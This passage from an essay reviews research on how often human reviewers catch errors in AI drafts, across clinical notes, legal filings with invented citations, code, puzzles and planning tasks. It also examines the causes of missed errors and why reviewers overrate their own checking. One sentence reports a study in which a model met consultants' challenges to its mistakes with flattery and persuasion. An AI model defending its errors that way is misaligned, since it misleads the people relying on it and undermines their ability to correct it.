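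The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the notes and invented content in 11.5%. They judged that 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. Omissions are hard to see in a draft, yet they were the most commonly reported error, perhaps because the physicians had been present at the visits and the survey asked about omissions directly. Nobody compared the notes with recordings, so these figures include only the errors the physicians noticed and can't give a detection rate. The physicians had also volunteered to try the scribe, and most assessed fewer notes than the researchers had asked for.

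The same project recorded how much physicians edited. Of the 960 notes with usable data, 14.9% were left unchanged. Most notes had nothing seriously wrong with them, so this figure doesn't measure the share of errors that physicians missed. The variation between physicians is more informative, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the AI's words and another changing 69.3%. Differences in specialty and writing style must explain some of this, but a hospital with such a range can't assume that physician review means the same thing for every note.

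### A case where review removed most errors

Clinicians have done much better with speech recognition, an older technology that turns a doctor's dictation into text without composing anything itself. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes by almost nine-tenths, from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Several differences could explain the better result. A misheard word often makes a sentence read strangely, while a generative model's mistake usually fits the sentence. Someone reviewing their own dictation also knows what they meant to say. Speech recognition mostly replaces words instead of leaving out topics, so there are fewer omissions to find. And when errors are that common, a reviewer expects to find one and keeps looking. The research was not designed to separate these explanations, but the first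 two suggest that review works best when errors look wrong on the page or the reviewer already knows the right answer. The consulting firm's analyst has neither advantage, having not written the profile and having half forgotten the annual report.

### Fabricated legal citations

A fabricated citation should be one of the easiest errors to catch, because a lawyer can usually find out whether a court decision exists by looking it up. Yet lawyers have been filing AI-invented cases for more than three years. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records the best-known early example, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers submitted at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers supplied copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

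In many of these cases, nobody on the filing side checked the citations. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute, 14 of the 60 cases cited in the defence lawyer's brief did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After he filed more false citations despite a warning, the judge entered judgment against his client.

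In a Louisiana case, a law clerk spotted fabricated quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with the chatbot Claude, but nobody reviewed the correction. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the lawyer asked Claude to correct the quotations and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented.

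Some fabrications have got past several readers who had good reason to check. The Los Angeles Times article *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) describes a California dispute in which one side cited two invented cases. The opposing law firm had the strongest motive to find a flaw in those citations, but it missed the fabrications and repeated them in its own filings, including a draft court order that a judge signed.

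Trial courts have also based decisions on invented cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a Georgia appeals court set aside an order in a divorce case because it relied on case law that did not exist. The wife pointed out the two fictitious cases on appeal. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in many state courts. If so, the judge was in much the same position as a reviewer of AI output, with a finished text to approve.

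At least two more such cases followed in Georgia in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that a trial court used a prosecutor's brief that cited non-existent cases when it refused a convicted murderer a new trial. The state's Supreme Court threw out that refusal. Berman's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026) reports that in June an appeals court found invented material, which it called "regrettable", in another order that a party's lawyer had drafted.

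Judges' offices have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary restraining order from a federal court in Mississippi that cited a non-existent decision, named the wrong parties and misquoted the law in dispute. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and the court said the draft should never have been published. In October 2026 a federal appeals court removed the judge from the case.

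The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains the most widely used database of such cases. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, it held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. The total in May was 1,455. The number of US entries involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October. Smaller national counts are growing too. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 suspected or confirmed UK cases by late October. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 284 Canadian decisions that mention problematic use of AI, 230 of which involve citations to nonexistent decisions.

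These counts show that fabricated citations escape review, but calculating a detection rate would also require the number of fabricated citations that lawyers removed before filing, which law firms have no reason to publish. The 361 US entries for 2026 are consistent with lawyers catching 99% of fabrications or 10%.

The counts also don't include every error that reviewers missed. A case enters Charlotin's database only if a court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference, which normally means that somebody noticed the problem and raised it. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, told the Los Angeles Times that thousands of cases may have gone unnoticed. The total can therefore rise because lawyers use AI more, because they check less, or because judges and opponents get better at spotting fabrications.

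Many of the entries involve no professional reviewer. By Vaquill's count, people representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. In Canada, 83% of the decisions examined concern people representing themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a tenancy dispute may not know that it can invent cases, so that person's failure to catch one is weak evidence of how well a trained reviewer checks.

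Academic peer review comes slightly closer to giving a rate, because the number of accepted papers is known. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two large computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two probably hallucinated references. This estimate excludes papers that reviewers rejected or authors corrected, and reviewers at such conferences concentrate more on a paper's argument and results than on whether every reference exists.

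### Code and reasoning puzzles

Reviewers of AI-written code have an advantage over the analyst because they can run the code to see whether it works, but they can still miss faults that the tests do not cover. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They then compared written reviews by paid human reviewers with those by models trained to criticise code.

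The models caught more of the bugs than the people did, but also reported more bugs that did not exist. People who worked with a model's review wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did by itself.

The comparison shows that paid human reviewers missed many findable bugs, but it is a poor guide to how many a developer would miss today, because the code samples were short and the reviewers had not worked on the software before. A developer reviewing a coding agent's work may have to check changes across many files, which is harder, but may also know the software well and have good automated tests.

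In general reasoning, the most direct evidence on whether people notice wrong answers comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of relying on one's own intuition or deliberation. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Many of them could choose to consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

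People chose to consult the assistant on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, they were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the assistant was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. When people consulted it and got a wrong answer, they adopted that answer about four times in five. In a later experiment, paying people for right answers and giving them immediate feedback improved their performance, but wrong answers from the assistant still made them less accurate.

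This result is worse than the medical ones, probably in part because of the setting. The participants were not experts, had no professional duty to check and lost little by being wrong. They also asked for the answer because they wanted help, whereas a reviewer's job is to find fault with it. But every puzzle could be solved with a little arithmetic or logic, so participants could have discovered that the assistant was wrong by working through the problem themselves, without an outside source.

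### Comparing the results

The table gives the detection rate, or the nearest measure, for each kind of work. It includes the EduPanel experiment, in which experts checked an AI's scores for teaching videos.

| Work checked | Study | Reviewers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies to patients | Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | Fixed about 33% of faulty drafts |
| Scores for teaching videos | Dong and colleagues | 12 experts in teaching | Objected to 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct scores |
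| Diagnoses | Qazi and colleagues | 44 AI-trained physicians | Right first diagnosis in 76.1% of cases when half the suggestions were wrong, and 90.5% when none were |
| Speech-recognition notes | Research cited in *For the record* | Human reviewers of clinical notes | Clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% |
| Computer code | McAleese and colleagues | Paid code reviewers | Caught fewer inserted bugs than AI models did |
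| Reasoning puzzles | Shaw and Nave | Members of the public | Adopted about 80% of the wrong answers they received |
| Legal citations | Charlotin | Lawyers, judges and people representing themselves | 2,184 known cases, but no rate |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they measure different things. The physicians in Biro's study succeeded only if the error was gone from the final message, while the EduPanel experts succeeded if they disagreed with a score. The physicians in the diagnosis trial could succeed without reading the AI's suggestion. Only the EduPanel result includes the false alarm rate needed to interpret it.

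The errors also differed in difficulty and frequency. A misspelt drug name, an invented court case and a missed emergency require different knowledge to detect, and each research team chose its own mixture, so an average catch rate across the studies would mostly reflect those choices. An organisation can get a better estimate from the study closest to its own work, adjusted for the differences. A team that checks AI drafts based on sources it has not recently read most resembles Biro's physicians. Unless its own test showed otherwise, I would expect such a team to miss at least half of the significant errors.

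Several of the results come from AI systems that developers have since replaced. The diagnosis trial used GPT-4o, the Davis physicians used a scribe from the summer of 2024, and the code experiment used models from the same period. *Mata v. Avianca* involved the early 2023 version of ChatGPT. The most recent products here are the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested in the summer of 2026, but their study did not measure what errors clinicians catch.

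The model's age matters less for the share of errors reviewers catch than for the rate at which the model makes them. Where researchers planted the errors, they chose the number and kind, so a better model would not have changed the test much. In daily use, a better model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, so reviewers could catch a smaller share even as fewer errors escape in total. None of the experiments in the table measured how many of a current model's own mistakes reviewers catch.

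## Why errors get past a careful reviewer

Conscientious reviewers still miss errors, for several separate reasons. A firm should work out the cause before choosing a remedy, because making reviewers wait ten seconds will only slow them down if they lack the right document. Most causes leave a recognisable pattern in how reviewers work.

### Rare errors

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of cases.

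Errors get past careful reviewers partly because people who keep finding nothing get used to answering "nothing here" and answer sooner. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, study this as a shift in people's threshold for objecting. Attention also drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches where targets appeared in 10% and 50% of trials, and concluded that people missed the rare targets mainly because their minds wandered.

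These experiments used images, so the size of the effect in document review is uncertain. Like a mammogram, an AI draft stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. But unlike a radiologist, who knows roughly what a tumour looks like, a reviewer of text may not know what kind of error to expect.

The effect of rare errors on reviewers' attention probably matters more as models improve. Suppose a firm switches to a better drafting model and the share of outputs with an error falls from 5% to 1%. Its reviewers now rarely find an error and become less watchful, so their detection rate falls from 60% to 40%.

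| Per 1,000 outputs | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 30 | 4 |
| Escaped errors | 20 | 6 |

Fourteen fewer errors escape with the new model, but a manager who looked only at the detection rate would conclude that things had got worse. With the old model, reviewers missed errors in 2% of outputs, so fewer errors would escape with any model whose error rate is below 2%, even if reviewers caught nothing. If the error rate fell only to 4% and detection still dropped to 40%, 24 errors would escape, more than with the old model. The same number would escape if a firm used the new model to produce four times as many documents.

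A firm probably has this problem if its reviewers do well in a test where half the drafts are faulty but miss the same kinds of error in daily work. Another sign is that they spend less and less time on each draft during a long run of clean ones.

Slowing people down did not stop them from missing rare targets in the laboratory. *Individual differences* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forced slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of trials with common targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare ones. These bursts also raised false alarms, as one would expect if they mainly made people more willing to report a target. Rewards can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding targets unequally helped people detect the rare ones, though rarity influenced their searches more than reward did.

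### The effort of checking

People also weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five experiments with 731 people. In the main task, participants picked which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

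The drawn route made no difference in small mazes, because people could easily solve those themselves. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where following a line is much less work than searching for a way out. The same route written as "left, up, right" did not help. When the researchers turned the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. Overreliance also fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

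Errors were easier to catch in the maze experiments than in most documents, because every wrong explanation contained a visible flaw. An AI tool can state a false revenue figure and justify it just as smoothly. The experiments therefore support giving reviewers evidence they can check quickly, but not more text to read.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, turns the same idea into a formula. The title refers to an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once, until bandaging a cut took longer than the second razor had saved. Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. Fixing an error takes R minutes, and an escaped one costs somebody c minutes later. A reviewer who checks for V minutes finds an existing error with probability

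1 − e^(−V/κ)

Each further minute is less likely than the last to turn anything up. The reviewer should stop when another minute costs more than it can be expected to save. That happens when the chance that the draft contains an unfound error has dropped to

q† = κ / (c − R)

Reaching that point takes κ × ln(q/q†) minutes. If q is already below q†, checking isn't worth starting.

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to fix, and an error that escapes wastes ten hours, so q† is about 0.85%. If 5% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should check each one for about 9 minutes and will catch 83% of the errors. If 1% do, the reviewer should check each for 50 seconds and will catch 15%. In both cases, about 8.5 errors escape per 1,000 drafts. On this account, a better model saves time but does not reduce escaped errors until its error rate falls below 0.85%.

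That conflicts with the earlier table, where escaped errors fell from 20 to 6. The results differ because Lijo's reviewer cuts back on checking much more than the reviewer in the table. Lijo has not tested the prediction on people, and the formula assumes at most one error per draft and no false alarms. A firm that changes models should count its escaped errors rather than assume they have fallen.

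The formula also shows how a firm and its reviewers can disagree about how much checking is enough. If a missed error loses the firm ten hours but the reviewer only one, the reviewer's threshold is 10%, so a draft with a 5% chance of error is not worth checking from the reviewer's point of view.

Reviewers act on the error rate they expect, which may be wrong. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked one-page briefs containing nine figures from company filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it usually checked nothing at 2% and always checked everything at 10% or higher.

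Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 draft briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew the error rate, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed errors only when it hadn't looked up such a line.

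This was one AI model following costs stated in its instructions, so it isn't direct evidence about people. The closest human parallel Lijo discusses is an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a problem that AI handled badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting finished in 26 minutes instead of 38, but were right only 60% of the time. Either too much trust or low stakes would produce that pattern, and the published data can't distinguish between them.

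People judge a tool partly by the errors they see it make. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

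Someone who did not mind risk and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would have bid up to about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Errors therefore made people more cautious, but by less than the drop in the tool's success rate would suggest. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted themselves as well as the tool. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones.

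The experiment measured people's willingness to use a tool, not how well they catch errors. Still, it gives a manager little reason to expect that one silly mistake in a draft will make a reviewer much more suspicious of the rest.

When reviewers miss errors because checking takes effort, they open the sources that are one click away and skip those they would have to search for, no matter how important the claim is.

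### Fluent text and plausible sources

Clear writing and references in a colleague's memo are some evidence of care, because both take work. A language model can produce both just as easily when the content is wrong, but readers still tend to take them as signs of accuracy.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused separate qualities of an answer, such as correctness and relevance. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and judged some wrong but well-formed answers credible. The study is better evidence of how such mistakes happen than of how often they happen.

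A citation is especially persuasive because it looks like the result of a check. If the profile gives €480 million with a reference to page 42 of the annual report, the analyst may feel that someone has already checked the figure. Opening page 42 would take a minute and settle whether it is correct. Asking the tool whether it is sure is a poor substitute. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which a model responded with flattery and other kinds of persuasion when consultants challenged its mistakes.

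A firm can recognise this cause when its reviewers catch clumsy errors, such as a misspelt name, but miss equally serious ones in polished sentences. Their comments are mostly about style, and they often cannot say which sources they opened.

### Anchoring on the draft

The order of work probably affects how strongly a draft anchors its reviewer. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, experts scored each teaching video before they saw the AI's scores, and seldom changed their own afterwards. Their first scores may have anchored them, which would protect them from bad suggestions but also make them slower to adopt good ones. No group saw the AI's scores first, so the size of that protection is unknown.

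To detect anchoring, a manager can have someone write a few documents without AI and compare them with reviewed AI drafts on the same subjects. If the reviewed drafts keep the AI's choice of topics and its conclusions, and change only the wording, the reviewers are probably anchoring.

### Omissions

An omission gives the reviewer no text to question, and looking for one takes far more effort than checking a figure. Rereading every article to see whether the profile left something out could take the analyst longer than writing the page. The cost-benefit account therefore predicts that even conscientious reviewers will seldom look for omissions.

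A document can also seem complete when something is missing. Axios reports on a Yale study of medical students in which AI-generated notes often left out details such as how long a symptom had lasted. Someone who had only the note wouldn't notice the omission unless they thought to ask about that detail.

When reviewers overlook omissions, they correct and delete text but hardly ever add any, and clients ask about things the document should have covered. Software can help catch them only if it compares the draft with the sources or with a list of required contents.

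### Checks that could not have found the error

Some reviewers make checks that would give the same result whether the output was right or wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects (faults that caused no visible failure). Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. They made generic checks, did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, or saw that evidence and misread it.

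The analyst would make the same mistake by confirming that the regional shares of revenue add up to 100%, which they can do even if the total is wrong. Records of time spent and boxes ticked will not reveal this problem, but a manager can find it by asking reviewers what their check would have shown if the output had been wrong.

### Workload and incentives

A reviewer who knows how to find an error may still lack the time or a reason to look. In *When humans stop thinking* (accepted in March 2026), Le and Kunz studied why service workers fail to check AI content. They ran six experiments in which 1,370 people imagined themselves in jobs such as handling refunds.

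In the first experiment, participants checked four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop against the facts they were given. One post wrongly said that the shop never closed, and another promised free shipping on every order. Some participants had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The others only had to do a basic check, which no manager would review.

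People who felt less accountable were more complacent about checking, and more complacent people were more likely to accept the wrong posts but no more or less likely to accept the correct ones. Le and Kunz found a similar link among 160 retail workers who checked a summary of customer feedback. But the analysis relied on people's own reports of how accountable they felt, so part of the link may reflect differences between people rather than the effect of the instructions. The participants also knew that no real customer would be harmed.

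In later experiments, feeling less accountable went with more complacency mainly when the task was complex and the workload heavy. Complacent people were less willing to check when they worked in an interdependent team, but not when they worked independently. They were also more inclined to accept a wrong warranty letter if the firm judged them on following its procedure, but not if it judged them on the result. That fits Bainbridge's warning about added steps that people complete without paying attention.

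Many firms reward output more than checking. Fahn and Li argue that firms should stop rewarding volume and speed, and promote people for catching subtle errors. Quicker drafting also doesn't always leave more time for review. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which more than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks.

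If reviewers miss errors because of their workload, they will catch a smaller share of errors when the queue is long. If they miss errors because of their incentives, the firm's performance reports will probably show how many documents each person reviewed but not how many errors they found.

### Matching friction to the cause

The following matches are inferences from how each cause works, and a firm should test them on its own reviewers.

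| Cause | Friction that could help | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare errors | Planted errors with immediate feedback | May raise false alarms |
| Effort of checking | A step that opens the supporting passage beside an important claim | Needs a source that settles the question |
| Fluent text and citations | Flags on unsupported passages | Reviewers may trust unflagged text more |
| Anchoring | Writing down one's own answer before seeing the draft | Uses up some of the time AI saves |
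| Omissions | A list of required contents to complete from the sources | Covers only what someone thought to list |
| Uninformative checks | A question about what would show the output to be wrong | Needs knowledge of the subject |
| Workload and incentives | Extra steps on the riskiest outputs only | Does not create time or change rewards |

Friction cannot give reviewers knowledge they lack, such as why the loss of a large customer matters. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a trial with medical students in which cognitive forcing, a technique meant to make people reason more carefully, did not reduce diagnostic errors. When reviewers lack knowledge, training or a more expert reviewer would be a better remedy.

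Deliberate friction also does little when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a second check improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons as the first. If an analyst and the tool both misread an accounting rule, the analyst can compare the draft with the annual report slowly and still approve it. Someone who understands the rule has to check the draft.

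Too little time and the wrong incentives are management problems, and friction can make the time shortage worse. If an analyst has three minutes for each profile and a new form takes two, one minute remains for reading the sources. The firm would do better to give the analyst fewer profiles or more time, and to count the errors found.

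## Why reviewers misjudge their own checking

Organisations often judge a review process by having reviewers sign an attestation that they checked the output, or by surveying them on how well the process works. These methods are useful only if reviewers know how well they check. In experiments, people have only a weak sense of when they are right, and AI help can leave them just as confident while they miss more.

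### Bias and sensitivity

Psychologists measure self-assessment in two ways. Bias is a person's estimated score minus the actual score, so a positive bias means overestimating oneself. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones.

Suppose Anna and Ben, two reviewers at the consulting firm, each review 20 drafts. They decide whether each one is fit to send and say how sure they are of the decision. Each of them gets 14 decisions right.

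| | Estimated score | Bias | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 14 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Ben | 19 | +5 | 98% | 90% |

Anna has no bias but also no sensitivity. She knows how many decisions she gets right, but not which ones. Ben greatly overestimates his accuracy, but he is a little less sure of the six decisions he got wrong than of the rest. If the firm rechecks the six decisions Ben is least sure of, it will find all his mistakes. Anna is equally sure of every decision, so the firm would have to pick six of hers at random and would find fewer than two mistakes on average.

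Researchers often express sensitivity as the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that someone is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ben's AUC is 1 and Anna's is 0.5, which is what guessing would give.

### How people rate their AI-assisted work

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), a team led by Aalto University in Finland, compared how well people reasoned with AI and how well they thought they had done. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, later published in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*, they gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once on each problem. They got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged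 13.7, slightly better than the people using it.

An earlier sample of 3,543 people averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI and overestimated themselves less. That suggests AI raised people's opinion of their work more than it improved the work. But another research team had tested the earlier sample, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Fernandes and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 452 people and its own control group. They also promised a bonus for accurate self-estimates.

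| Second experiment | Actual score | Estimated score | Bias | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | +3.8 | 0.62 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | +3.9 | 0.61 |

In this fairer comparison, AI raised scores and self-estimates by about the same amount. People without AI overestimated themselves just as much as people with it, so the result does not support the title of *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an announcement from HIIT, a Helsinki research institute. A safer conclusion is that neither AI help nor the promise of a bonus corrected the overconfidence people already had.

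Weak performers usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues also report that this effect disappeared when people used AI. In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group overestimated itself by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7, but a gap like that appears automatically if everyone guesses about 17 regardless of how they did. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to separate an overestimate that everybody shares from a poor sense of one's own level. They found both when people worked without AI, but clear evidence only of the shared overestimate when people used it.

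One likely reason is that AI made people's scores more alike. In the first experiment, 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Even the best scorers overestimated themselves, so a firm can't avoid the problem by asking only its strongest reviewers how the checking is going.

Participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. The correlation was weak, at about 0.2 in both experiments, and accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in HIIT's announcement that higher AI literacy "brings more overconfidence", but a correlation can't show that one causes the other. Participants rated their own literacy, and someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may well overrate their test score too. The finding is a good reason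 not to exempt technically minded staff from checks, but it isn't evidence that training people about AI makes them worse reviewers.

### Losing the answer "I don't know"

Reviewers sometimes have to admit that they cannot tell whether a statement is right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on how AI advice affects people's willingness to do this. The 3,132 participants were given difficult questions and could always decline to answer. According to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, the questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose them because the AI almost always got them wrong.

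In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Accuracy fell largely because the researchers chose questions the AI gets wrong, so the drop doesn't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. The fall in declined questions is more informative, because people could still have doubted the AI's wrong answers and declined to answer.

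The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that confidence also rose, from 30% to 76%, though it "nearly doubled" according to the paper's own summary. If these percentages are people's estimates of their chance of being right, people working alone were about as confident as they should have been, while people with AI were far too confident.

The effect persisted when the advice simply appeared on the screen, as an AI draft does for a reviewer. In three of the experiments, the researchers paid for right answers and penalised wrong ones. People then followed the AI less and declined to answer more often, though still much less often than people without AI.

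Unlike the participants, reviewers usually have a source to check. But many claims in a draft have no source to hand, and a form that offers only "approve" and "reject" gives reviewers no way to report this. A third option, "could not verify", would be easy to add, but it would work only if managers don't treat choosing it as a failure to do the job.

### Feeling confident about an incomplete plan

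The film questions each had one right answer, whereas many AI drafts are wrong because they leave something out. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied this kind of error in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. They asked 200 people to plan four events, including a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Participants could request an AI-generated plan, from which the researchers had secretly removed one important step.

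People who took the advice wrote fuller plans, covering 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for people who declined it. But only 15% of their plans included the missing step, while 30% of the plans written without advice did. The screen had warned them that AI can make mistakes and that they should consider checking important information, and the most complete plan earned a $10 bonus.

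Better planners may have been more likely to decline the advice, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which they randomly assigned 300 people to receive it or not. This time they removed three steps from the AI's plan. People who received the plan included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for people who didn't.

Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after planning each event. Receiving the incomplete plan made them more confident in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also raised self-confidence, but the evidence for this is thin. Average self-confidence was the same with and without the AI's plan, after adjusting for how confident people were at the start. They base their conclusion on a slightly looser link between the ratings before and after the task. Still, people who had the AI's plan missed more of the removed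 steps and felt no less sure of themselves. Their confidence had some basis, since the plans written with AI were fuller overall.

### Wording, length and missing feedback

Reviewers also have to judge how reliable the AI is, and its style affects that judgement. Mark Steyvers and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were right. The questions ranged from school to professional level, and each person saw 40. People consistently overestimated the model's accuracy (UC Irvine, 2025).

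The model's internal confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were correct than its ordinary prose was. Steyvers calls the mismatch between the model's confidence and people's belief in its answers the "calibration gap". The "discrimination gap" is the difference between how well people can distinguish right answers from wrong ones and how well the model's confidence does. The two gaps correspond roughly to bias and sensitivity, applied to the AI's work instead of one's own.

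In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote the answers to include "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", depending on the model's internal confidence. People were more confident in answers with more confident wording, and they became better at judging which answers were right. But they also trusted longer explanations more, even when the answers were no more accurate.

Wording can help reviewers only if it reflects a real difference in reliability, and in most business documents it won't. A company profile normally states revenue without hedging, and a firm may have instructed the tool to write confidently.

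Fluent text can also affect how well people think they understand a problem. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes one explanation for the Aalto results, the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which a clear, instant explanation makes people feel that they understand a problem more deeply than they do. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that would normally prompt people to monitor their own thinking. The Aalto experiments did not test this explanation directly, and people without AI were equally overconfident, so fluency can't fully explain the overconfidence.

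Lack of feedback is another cause of poor self-evaluation, according to the same review. Reviewers know about every error they catch, but hear about only a few of those they miss. A reviewer who has caught 30 errors this year and heard about one they missed will naturally believe they catch nearly everything, even if another 40 reached clients who never noticed.

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 187 users of language models in Germany, Switzerland and Austria about false output. About two-thirds said they had encountered it, and 58% of those recognised it mainly by its poor quality. People may therefore miss well-written falsehoods and leave them out when they estimate how often they are fooled. One respondent said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

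### What people say about checking

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 on behalf of Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. Another 24% said they checked rarely or not at all.

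Other surveys seem to show much less checking. Ryser and colleagues cite one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and another by EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. All these figures could be accurate, because someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say both that they sometimes check and that they sometimes don't. A firm that asked its reviewers such questions would learn little about how many outputs they had checked and nothing about how well they had checked them.

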